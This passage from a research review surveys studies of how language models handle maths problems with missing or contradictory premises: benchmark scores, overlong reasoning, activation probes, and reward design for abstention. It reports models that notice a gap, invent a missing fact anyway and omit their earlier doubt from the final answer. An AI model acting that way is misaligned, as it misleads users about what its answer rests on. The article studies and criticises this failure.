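| GLM-5 | 49.5 | 73.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8 | 60.6 | 11.3 |
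| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1 | 50.5 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4 | 50.5 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 5.1 | 8.0 |

The best solver, Gemini 3 Pro, solved three times as many valid problems as GLM-5 but identified fewer flaws. The differences among the top five models are small for a test of 99 problems, but Qwen3-235B's score is far too low to be due to chance. GLM-5 identified nearly three quarters of the flaws in at least one attempt but only half in an average attempt, so on many problems it noticed the flaw in some attempts and missed it in others.

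Extra reasoning did not clearly help GPT-OSS-120B with the flawed problems. With more reasoning effort and a longer output limit, the model solved 29.7 per cent of the valid problems at least once in three tries, up from 18.5 per cent. Its equivalent score on the flawed problems fell from 60.6 to 55.6 per cent, a difference of only five problems.

Son and colleagues do not report missing assumptions separately from contradictions, so readers can't tell from the scores which kind of flaw the models overlooked. The set may also be harder than a random sample of flawed problems. Reviewers found some suspicious submissions because a model's convincing solution disagreed with the author's, which would favour flaws that models tend to miss. All the models in the table date from early 2026 or before, and several have newer versions.

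### How much does an explicit question explain?

CRITIC-math provides the cleanest evidence because it tested the same models on the same problems with and without an instruction to ask. The instruction added about 20 to 30 points on the MATH-500 problems with a missing premise, so the models could evidently have recognised many of the gaps they had passed over.

Tong and colleagues' figures imply an even larger effect. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on solvable problems only, then tested it on UMWP, a set of school maths problems that people had altered to be unanswerable. It averaged 8.8 on the 100-point scale, so it avoided a definite answer on at most 18 per cent of the problems. When the prompt also told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it did so on 74 per cent of them, by a simpler scoring method. On another set of unanswerable problems,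 the figures were at most 19 per cent without the added instruction and 52 per cent with it. The difference between the scoring methods is too small to explain such large gaps.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found an improvement when they used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, to describe the situations in which a model should abstain. The prompt raised recall for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models without much loss of precision. They doubt that it improves the models' underlying ability to reason about uncertainty. If they are right, the original scores didn't measure only that ability either. They may also have reflected a tendency to treat every maths problem as solvable, the same classroom rule followed by the children who calculated the captain's age.

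Models do best on short problems when the prompt explicitly lets them answer that they are not sure. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models either to solve each one or to answer "not sure". On school maths problems written as equations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 for the "not sure" answers was 65 per cent, and it rose to 97 per cent when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's rose from 30 to 84 per cent. Random labelling would score 43 per cent, so GPT-4o did worse than chance when it wasn't asked to reason step by step. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only 22 and 12 per cent with the two prompts, but reached 75 per cent after seeing four worked examples.

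On the planning problems, the models rarely took the same option of answering "not sure". About 42 per cent of the problems lacked a needed fact, but without step-by-step prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "not sure" only 4.6 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 1.4 per cent and GPT-4o 0.7 per cent. Ouyang also gave models an explicit instruction about missing facts, and GPT-4o still overlooked 61 per cent of the gaps in eight-step problems.

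Whether a test explicitly asks if information is missing therefore explains much of the difference in results between tests when the gap is easy to find, but much less when finding it takes a long search. In a short problem, a model may only need to be willing to say that a fact is missing. In a long one, it has to follow the chain of facts back from the question until it reaches a quantity that the problem gives no way to determine.

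Asking models about missing facts also seems to cause fewer false alarms than asking about unnecessary ones, which caused them frequently in *RHIM*. In CRITIC-math, models told to ask for missing information asked needless questions on at most 8 per cent of complete problems. One likely reason is that a model can confirm that a problem is complete by solving it, whereas showing that a theorem needs all its hypotheses requires finding a counterexample for each one.

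## Why do models that notice a gap still give an answer?

In early 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than two and a half times as much when a school maths problem lacked a needed number as when the problem was complete. It almost always wrote early on that something might be missing, but five times out of six it still gave an answer. Later measurements point to two separate failures behind such answers: models never mention many of the gaps, and they answer despite many of those they do mention.

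### Long responses to unsolvable problems

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made four sets of problems that nobody could solve as written:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(*a* + *b*)?"
- 300 school problems with the story from one problem and the question from another, so that a story about cookies might end with a question about pencils
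- 582 GSM8K problems with one number removed
- 58 competition problems with one necessary premise removed

They checked the altered school problems by hand to make sure none was still solvable. The prompt contained only the problem, with no hint that anything might be missing. GPT-4o read the last two paragraphs of each response and judged whether the model had abstained. The table gives results for the GSM8K problems.

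| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Ratio | Abstained when number missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7 |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5 |

Fan and colleagues put the increase in response length at two to four times. Much of DeepSeek-R1's extra text consisted of guesses. It used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response when a number was missing, and about four times when the problem was complete.

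In one problem, Kyle buys last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the question is what it cost originally. DeepSeek-R1 soon wrote that the original price could not be worked out because the problem gave no discount. It then considered whether the question was about sales tax, whether it was a trick, and whether an earlier problem had stated the discount. More than 30 paragraphs later, it assumed a discount of 25 per cent and answered $26. The complete GSM8K problem states that same discount, so the model may have been recalling the deleted fact. In its final response, the model called the figure "a common assumption" but did not mention that it had earlier judged the problem unsolvable.

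Fan and colleagues measured how often this happens by splitting each chain of thought into paragraphs and asking GPT-4o whether each one expressed a suspicion that the answer depended on an unstated condition. For four reasoning models, 83 to 100 per cent of responses to incomplete GSM8K problems contained such a suspicion. On average, the first suspicion appeared between the second and fourth paragraphs.

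These percentages are probably too high. DeepSeek-R1's responses had 54 paragraphs on average, and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of paragraphs, it would find at least one doubt in 94 per cent of responses of that length, even if no response expressed doubt. Fan and colleagues found the judge unstable, and they did not report how often it found doubts in responses to complete problems. But at that error rate, the first false flag would usually come after the second paragraph, so many of the early doubts are probably real.

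The same thing can happen with contradictory problems. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that need little or no reasoning. In one, a recipe uses 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60 per cent, and the frosting and the glaze share the rest equally, which would be 40 mL each, but the frosting is also said to use 70 mL. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 quickly noticed the conflict, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. With an instruction in the prompt to avoid such traps, it responded correctly within 2,760 tokens.

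### Counting detection and abstention separately

Gu and colleagues use three rates to separate missed gaps from gaps that a model notices and then ignores. All three apply to insufficient problems:

- The detection rate is the share of responses that recognise anywhere that something is missing.
- The overall abstention rate is the share of responses whose final answer is an abstention.
- Abstention given detection is the share of responses with a detected gap that end in abstention.

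They tested two open reasoning models on Fan and colleagues' problems and on history, mathematics, science and medical questions from *AbstentionBench*. They also tried two remedies. One was a prompt instructing the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. The other was plain reinforcement learning on a mix of complete and incomplete problems, with rewards for answering the complete ones correctly and abstaining on the incomplete ones.

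According to the paper's text, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected 77.8 per cent of the gaps after this training and abstained on 63.6 per cent, but the paper's results tables give a detection rate of 69.4 per cent. These two detection rates imply that the model abstained after 82 or 92 per cent of its detections, respectively. The paper reports 91.7 per cent for abstention given detection, which fits the lower detection rate, so the table below uses 69.4.

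Subtracting the abstention rate from the detection rate shows how many unsupported answers came from models that had noticed the gap. This works only if models noticed the gap every time they abstained, as they did in all 200 abstentions that Gu and colleagues' annotators checked.

| Model | Condition | Gap not detected (%) | Detected, but answered (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Unchanged | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |
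| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Prompt to check | 27.2 | 7.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Plain reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 5.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Unchanged | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Prompt to check | 43.5 | 3.8 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Plain reinforcement learning | 35.3 | 12.0 | 52.7 |

In the unchanged models, 60 to 67 per cent of the unsupported answers came without a recorded detection of the gap, so answering despite a detected gap was common but was the smaller problem. After either remedy, undetected gaps accounted for an even larger share of the remaining unsupported answers. For Qwen3 after training, that share is 84 per cent, or 61 per cent if the higher detection rate is correct.

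The detection rate comes from an LLM judge that read each response in full. The judge agreed with human labels on about 96 per cent of 300 responses, so the rate is a fair measure of what models write. But the judge's prompt stated that the question lacked necessary information, and the human annotators also accepted implicit recognition, so a passing doubt could count as much as a firm conclusion. The rate also can't measure whether a model internally registered a gap it didn't write about.

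The overall abstention rate measures what the user receives, but it doesn't explain why a model answered. Abstention given detection comes closest to measuring whether models act on what they notice, though it can rise just because a model mentions fewer gaps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had the same overall abstention rate, 52.7 per cent, with the prompt and after training. Its abstention given detection was 93.3 per cent with the prompt and 81.4 per cent after training, only because the prompted model mentioned fewer of the gaps it went on to ignore.

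### How people handle such problems

People do not seem to get stuck in the same way. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, recruited 126 people online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions from a set of 24. The set was split evenly between school maths and common sense, and half of the 24 questions had no definite answer. Participants chose "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed either their answer or what was missing.

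The human participants spent about the same time on answerable and unanswerable questions. The estimated difference was 3 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 per cent in one direction to 21 per cent in the other. On the maths problems, they probably took slightly longer when there was an answer to calculate. People also overlook missing facts, since the participants were better at recognising answerable questions than unanswerable ones, mainly because of the maths problems.

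Seven reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants did. Their chains of thought were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and probably longer. An LLM judge looked for the first sentence in each chain that mentioned something missing. At least about three quarters of the text came after that sentence.

This judge had a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent (the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention missing information and on sentences that don't). If it wrongly flagged 13 per cent of ordinary sentences, it would raise its first false alarm at about the eighth sentence on average. Some of the early recognitions in a long chain could therefore be false alarms.

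The comparison also favours the human participants. They had seen an example of each kind of question, and they had to decide first whether a question was answerable. The models' prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop as soon as they found a gap, but it didn't require a separate decision. The analysis excluded a third of the people recruited, which probably removed the least careful. In a small, informal check, Bamgbose and colleagues gave 25 of their prompts, without a warning, to engineers and researchers they worked with, and the answers were still 82 per cent correct.

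### Stopping a model halfway

If a model has recognised a gap but keeps going, it should be able to abstain when someone interrupts it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* with five open reasoning models and 1,000 unanswerable maths problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. When the models did not, they either gave an answer based on an invented fact or were still repeating the same reasoning when they reached the 10,000-token limit.

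Liu and colleagues revisited these failed responses and asked the models for an immediate answer at intermediate points, such as each "wait" or paragraph break. The models could abstain correctly in more than half of the circular cases and in a notable share of the cases that had ended in an invented fact. They could often also explain what was missing, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers asked them why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

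At these interruptions, the models also answered "I don't know" less often, and with lower probability, in responses that eventually failed than in responses that ended in abstention. Liu and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a gap but aren't confident enough to act on it. The lower probability could also mean that the models had recognised the gap less clearly, in which case they failed partly because they didn't detect it well enough.

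### Signs of a gap in a model's activations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models recognised a gap without saying so. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text). The probes became better at telling answerable from unanswerable problems as the reasoning went on, and most were more than 80 per cent accurate by the end, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But by then the chain of thought might already contain a sentence such as "the price is not given", so the probes may have been detecting what the model had written rather than an unstated judgement.

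Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, avoided this problem by reading the activations just before the model began its response. They gave two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, questions about a passage that might or might not contain the answer. Treating the activations as a list of numbers, **h**, they calculated

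**v** = (average **h** for unanswerable questions) − (average **h** for answerable questions)

at many places in the model and kept the most useful **v**. A new question's score is how far its activations point in that direction. Sorting questions by this score gave an F1 between 75.9 and 96.4 per cent, so the models had some internal sign of whether the passage contained the answer before they wrote a word.

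The direction may represent the act of abstaining as much as knowledge of the gap. Lavi and colleagues chose it because adding it to the activations made the model more likely to reply "unanswerable". When they added it at full strength, the models abstained on 96.8 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 95.2 per cent of the answerable ones. The cut-off score needed adjusting for each dataset, and the method still worked poorly on questions with false presuppositions, where the F1 was about 60 per cent. None of the datasets involved mathematical problems, and neither model was a reasoning model, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 "knew" Kyle's problem was unsolvable.

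Acting on the internal signal helped in one study but not in another. Liu and colleagues monitored a probe while the model reasoned, and encouraged the model to abstain when the probe indicated that the problem was unanswerable. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54.2 to 78.2 per cent, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only 1.5 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a broader mix of questions, and found no gain. The model abstained on 79.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions without the method and 79.2 per cent with it, and with the method it also abstained on a third of the answerable ones. Their prompt already told the model to stop when it found a gap, which may have left little to improve.

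### Invented facts that a model can use

A model may also be less likely to mention a gap if something is available to fill it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested this by adding an invented fact to the question. In one problem, Jones has 14 items and the text gives no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that there was no financial information and it couldn't determine the total. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without comment.

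Madiraju gave four open models 150 GSM8K problems in each of four versions. Each version contained an invented fact that was either usable in a calculation or useless, and that concerned either a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentioned. A program searched the responses for phrases such as "cannot be determined" and for definite answers. The table gives the results for facts about people in the problem. A response that hedged and then answered counts in both pairs of columns.

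| Model | Flagged, useless fact (%) | Flagged, usable fact (%) | Answered, useless fact (%) | Answered, usable fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7 | 78.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 |

For both kinds of person, when a fact was usable rather than useless, the models flagged it 8 to 30 points less often and gave an answer 9 to 37 points more often. The difference in flagging was smaller for the larger model in each family, but was still present.

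Madiraju points out that answering $42 can be legitimate conditional reasoning. The prompt contained no instruction to reject facts that appeared only in the question, and people ordinarily accept what a questioner asks them to suppose. Under the definition of sufficiency used here, $42 is the correct answer, because the $3 is one of the stated facts and the problem therefore has exactly one answer. By the same definition, Gemma-4-E2B was wrong to flag 55 per cent of the problems that the invented fact had made solvable. The result does show that models check less when they have something to calculate with. That matters most when the fact comes from a retrieved document or another program, because neither has the authority to decide what the problem assumes.

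The conditional reading is harder to defend for some responses to a passage on the Normans, in which models wrote that the passage itself stated the invented fact. Madiraju also gave Gemma-4-E2B partly finished chains of thought with one intermediate value deleted or replaced by a wrong one. When the change came late in the chain, the model reached the correct answer 97.9 per cent of the time after a deletion but only 34.5 per cent of the time after a replacement. It flagged the wrong value in 34 per cent of cases, although it could have checked the value against the problem.

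Another experiment compared prompts that ask for a missing fact with prompts that assert it. On GSM8K, three models flagged the asserted version 11 to 38 percentage points less often. On passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, Gemma-4-E2B's rate fell by 42 points, but the two Qwen models flagged nearly everything in both versions. The Qwen results are evidence that the effect does not appear in every model and task. Madiraju calls them uninformative because the rates were already at their ceiling, but a ceiling would not hide the predicted decrease.

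Contrary to Madiraju's expectation, models acting as judges did not show the same leniency towards invented facts. When asked whether a worked solution's answer followed, they passed 78 to 99 per cent of solutions with a step deleted, which is often defensible because a reader can infer the step. The largest judge flagged invented facts 29.3 per cent of the time and deleted steps 4.7 per cent of the time.

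Madiraju tried to fix this problem by telling Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding, but the model did worse. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8 to 39.2 per cent, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 per cent. The test used only one prompt and one small model. The model had to choose a label before working through the problem, which may not work when a gap only becomes visible during the calculation.

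### Habit, doubt, cooperation or oversight?

In CRITIC-math, models asked for missing facts far more often when told to ask if necessary, which suggests that they answer out of habit. Permission to abstain has had even larger effects in other tests. On the 50 unanswerable prompts in *DNR Bench*, allowing models to abstain raised Claude 3.7's score with extended thinking from 12 to 82 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 42 to 98 per cent. In Gu and colleagues' test, the prompt tripled Qwen3's abstention rate, and the model still answered 98.8 per cent of the complete problems.

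A model can also learn this habit from another model's responses. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer responses to GSM8K problems and abstained less often on the incomplete ones.

An instruction can also replace one habit with another. Some *DNR Bench* prompts describe a difficult scientific problem that a friend is working on and then ask something simple, such as how things are going. The instructions lowered GPT-4o's score on these prompts from 84 to 8 per cent. In an example that Bamgbose and colleagues examined, the model no longer answered the simple question.

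The habit of answering and the failure to detect a gap also partly overlap. Gu and colleagues' prompt raised Qwen3's detection rate from 52.9 to 72.8 per cent, so with prompting the model could find some of the gaps it otherwise missed. Other gaps, such as those in Ouyang's eight-step problems, are hard to find even with a warning.

Weak commitment best explains the long, circular responses and the abstentions that appear when someone interrupts those responses. It may result from the habit of answering. A model that has learned to expect a solution to every problem may not settle on its own finding that there is none, and DeepSeek-R1 spent much of its response to Kyle's problem looking for a reading that would make it solvable. Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve and Tsvilodub and colleagues' SURE reward are training methods meant to make models act on that finding sooner.

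Cooperation is a better explanation for using a supplied price than for inventing a missing one. When people in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study answered an unanswerable question, they often resolved an ambiguity in a sensible way. For example, they might name their own country's prime minister when the question didn't specify a country. Models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has, and calculate with it. Someone who asks about the prime minister would probably welcome the guess, but an answer calculated from an invented number of students is of little use.

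Madiraju proposes an experiment in which the prompt explicitly tells models to rely only on the original problem. This would help separate cooperation from a failure to check, because a model that still answered $42 for Jones's items could not be following the questioner's wishes.

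## Does training on solvable problems weaken the recognition of missing facts?

One small model replied "I don't know" to 30 per cent of a set of unsolvable school problems before reinforcement learning on solvable maths problems, and to 8 per cent afterwards. When a tenth of the training problems were unsolvable, it gave that reply to 85 per cent. Training only on solvable problems can therefore make a model abstain less. It is harder to tell whether the model also gets worse at recognising that a fact is missing, because most tests score only its final reply.

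### What the reward favours

The simplest reward in reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If the model has a probability *p* of solving a problem, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Training therefore favours answering any problem the model sometimes gets right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs λ points, answering earns on average

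*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

This is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, only when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the threshold is 75 per cent. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) credit the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

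The rule concerns a model's doubt about its own answer. It doesn't determine how the model handles problems with missing facts, because standard training sets leave those problems out, and a penalty doesn't make up for their absence. A model that solves 95 per cent of every kind of problem in its training set is above the 75 per cent threshold for every kind, so it can get the highest score by always answering.

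Adding problems with missing facts to the training data would not help under the simplest reward, because every response to them would score 0. Developers have to penalise answers to these problems or reward the model for abstaining, as in *Abstain-R1* (2026).

If a model trains only on solvable problems, any effect on how it handles problems with missing facts must come from what it learned on the solvable ones. It may learn that every problem has an answer and miss more gaps, or it may get better at following a chain of facts and find more of them.

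### One model, saved after each training stage

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the effect in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training starts with a Llama 3.1 base model, which has only learned to continue text. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, which teaches it to favour the better of two responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses mathematics problems and instructions for which a program can check the response.

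The table gives averages over all the kinds of question in *AbstentionBench*.

| After this stage | 8B, correct answers (%) | 8B, abstention recall (%) | 70B, correct answers (%) | 70B, abstention recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 44 | 50 | 49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| Preference tuning | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |

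Reinforcement learning lowered average recall by only one or two points. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correct answers unduly influences how models treat uncertain questions, but such a small change in one run at each model size is weak evidence for that.

The averages also obscure a sharp drop in recall on questions with missing context during supervised fine-tuning. The finished models did worse on these questions than the base models had. Kirichenko and colleagues think the fine-tuning data contained too few of them. If so, the decline came mainly from training on example responses that nearly always gave an answer, before reinforcement learning began.

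Part of that drop may be a scoring error, because base models often fail to answer a question directly and an LLM judge could misclassify some of these responses as abstentions. The gains in other categories are also uncertain, because the Tülu training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the datasets in the test.

Comparing copies from a single run rules out differences in size, architecture and initial training, but it can't separate the effect of a stage's method from that of its data, since both change together. The choice of data and recipe can matter a great deal. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the 8B base model reached a recall of 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the finished Tülu model.

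### Reasoning models and their counterparts

A larger fall appeared when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models that their developers had started from.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Abstention recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, made from it | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 75 | 71 |
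| s1.1-32B, made from it | 80 | 43 |

The paper gives the average fall in recall as 24 per cent, but the figures imply 24 percentage points, since recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. Those losses are 30 and 39 per cent of the original recall. The reasoning models also did worse on the mathematics and science questions with missing context, although their extra training was meant to improve performance in those fields.

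Each reasoning model is its counterpart with extra training, so that training is a plausible cause. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its 70B model by training Llama 3.3 to imitate the full DeepSeek-R1, which tends to answer unsolvable problems, and Fan and colleagues found that imitation alone can pass on this tendency.

The test conditions also differed. The reasoning models had 4,000 tokens for their chain of thought, after which the testers made them give a final answer. For s1.1, the testers did this by inserting the words "Final Answer:", which may discourage the model from replying that the problem has no answer.

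Some of the loss occurred because models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but left it out of their final answers. When the judge read the chain of thought as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, and recall rose. Precision fell, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself. Many of the additional doubts were therefore about solvable problems.

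A reasoning model can still abstain often. OpenAI's o1 answered 80 per cent of the answerable questions correctly and had a recall of 66 per cent, close to GPT-4o's 69 per cent. OpenAI has not released a version of o1 without the reasoning training, so nobody outside the company can tell how that training affected its recall.

Tsvilodub and colleagues extended the comparison to six pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Olmo, Falcon, Phi and Llama families. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining when they should than at answering correctly when they could, mainly because of four of the pairs. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing.

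The reported difference between the two groups is 1.67 on a log-odds scale. For example, if an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model both succeed on 80 per cent of answerable questions, and the instruction-tuned model abstains on 80 per cent of unanswerable ones, the reasoning model would abstain on only about 43 per cent of those.

However, that number measures the gap between the ability to answer and the ability to abstain. Reasoning training usually improves answering, so the gap could widen even if abstention stayed the same. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the gap, but comparing paired releases cannot establish this, because two models from one family may also differ in their training data and other stages of training. In the Llama pair, Meta trained one model and DeepSeek the other. Half of the test questions also came from *AbstentionBench*,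 so the two studies are only partly independent.

### More reasoning without more training

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long a model could reason, without changing the model itself. They interrupted s1.1 at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer limits, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention recall fell on UMWP, the set of unanswerable school problems, and did not improve on the shortened GSM8K problems. Cutting its reasoning short is therefore unlikely to have caused the low recall.

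DeepSeek-R1-Distill followed the same pattern on science questions and on the mathematics questions from MMLU. On the school problems it often stopped reasoning before 512 tokens, so raising the limit had little to act on. The results for o1 were mixed:

| o1's reasoning effort | GPQA, recall (%) | GSM8K, recall (%) | MMLU mathematics, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63 | 96 | 71 |
| Medium | 78 | 95 | 70 |
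| High | 60 | 95 | 68 |

On GPQA's science questions, medium reasoning effort did best by a wide margin, while effort hardly mattered on the other two sets. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always reduce abstention. In Li and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o much better at choosing "not sure". A model that has learned to keep searching for an answer may use extra tokens to invent one, but other models may use them to check the information they have.

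### The hallucination tax

The clearest evidence about training data comes from experiments in which researchers trained the models themselves. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On solvable problems, a correct answer earned 1 point and everything else earned 0, so a wrong answer scored no worse than "I don't know".

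After this training, all four models refused less often on three sets of unanswerable questions. Shi, Zhao and Song call this loss the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP fell from 30 to 8 per cent. The models had not refused often before the training either, averaging between 0 and 20 per cent.

To test whether different training data would prevent the loss, the researchers built SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math). They had o3-mini rewrite competition problems by deleting a key fact or making it vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something not in the problem, or removing the question. The model could skip problems unsuited to these changes.

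In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from a list that runs from 1 to 69. If the problem doesn't say that the list starts at 1, the list could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. Given this version, a model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included SUM problems, it worked out that neither the first number nor the length of the list was given, and replied "I don't know".

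The table compares training on solvable problems only with training in which SUM problems replaced 10 per cent of the data. The model earned the point on a SUM problem by answering "I don't know".

| Model | UMWP refused, solvable only (%) | UMWP refused, 10% SUM (%) | SUM test refused, solvable only (%) | SUM test refused, 10% SUM (%) | GSM8K solved, solvable only (%) | GSM8K solved, 10% SUM (%) |
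|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 73 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 2 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 0 | 75 | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 |

For each model, the two kinds of run used the same settings and differed only in the data. This is much better evidence than a comparison of separately released models, and it indicates that the cause was what the training set lacked rather than reinforcement learning itself.

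The effect depended on how much of the training data came from SUM. One per cent made little difference. The smallest model began to refuse only at 30 per cent, and then did so about 90 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell to about 45 per cent, from 55 with no SUM problems, and Llama's fell from 36 to 25. Some of that loss may come from having half as many solvable problems to learn from.

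SUM also contained some faulty problems. Two of the researchers checked 300 that o3-mini had rewritten and judged 87 per cent of them correct, so training probably rewarded some unjustified refusals. For the test set, they kept only problems that people had verified, 246 in total.

The experiment is a better test of whether models give one particular reply than of whether they recognize missing facts. It counted a response as a refusal only if the final box contained "I don't know", so a model that explained which fact was missing and then gave a conditional answer received no credit. The drop in score after training on solvable problems could therefore be partly because models used that phrase less often.

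Shi, Zhao and Song argue that the models trained on SUM had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because they also refused factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94 per cent of these, up from 1 per cent. But the factual test contained no answerable questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like a solvable maths problem would have done just as well.

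Training on solvable problems also does not always weaken a model's recognition of missing facts. After Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on solvable problems alone, it still said "I don't know" to most UMWP problems when the prompt invited that answer. Qwen3-8B is a newer model that had already been trained extensively, which may have made its abstention harder to remove.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

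Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold rule on GSM8K in experiments published in November 2026. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose answers to the training problems were right 70.1 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty λ is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. The model should learn to answer at lower penalties and to abstain at higher ones. They trained it for 100 steps at each of four penalties and tested it on 500 other problems.

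| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays (%) | Abstained after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37 | 1 and 3 (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65 | 3 |
| 2.93 | 75 | 6 |
| 9.38 | 90 | At least 99 (two runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2 per cent. The rule correctly predicts the outcome at three of the penalties. At a penalty of 2.93, it predicts that the model should stop answering, because its starting accuracy of 70 per cent is below the 75 per cent threshold. But the model's accuracy rose above 75 per cent within 40 steps, while it was still answering most problems, and from then on answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. At the highest penalty, its accuracy reached only 77 to 80 per cent and it gradually stopped answering. The "race" in the paper's title is between improving and ceasing to answer.

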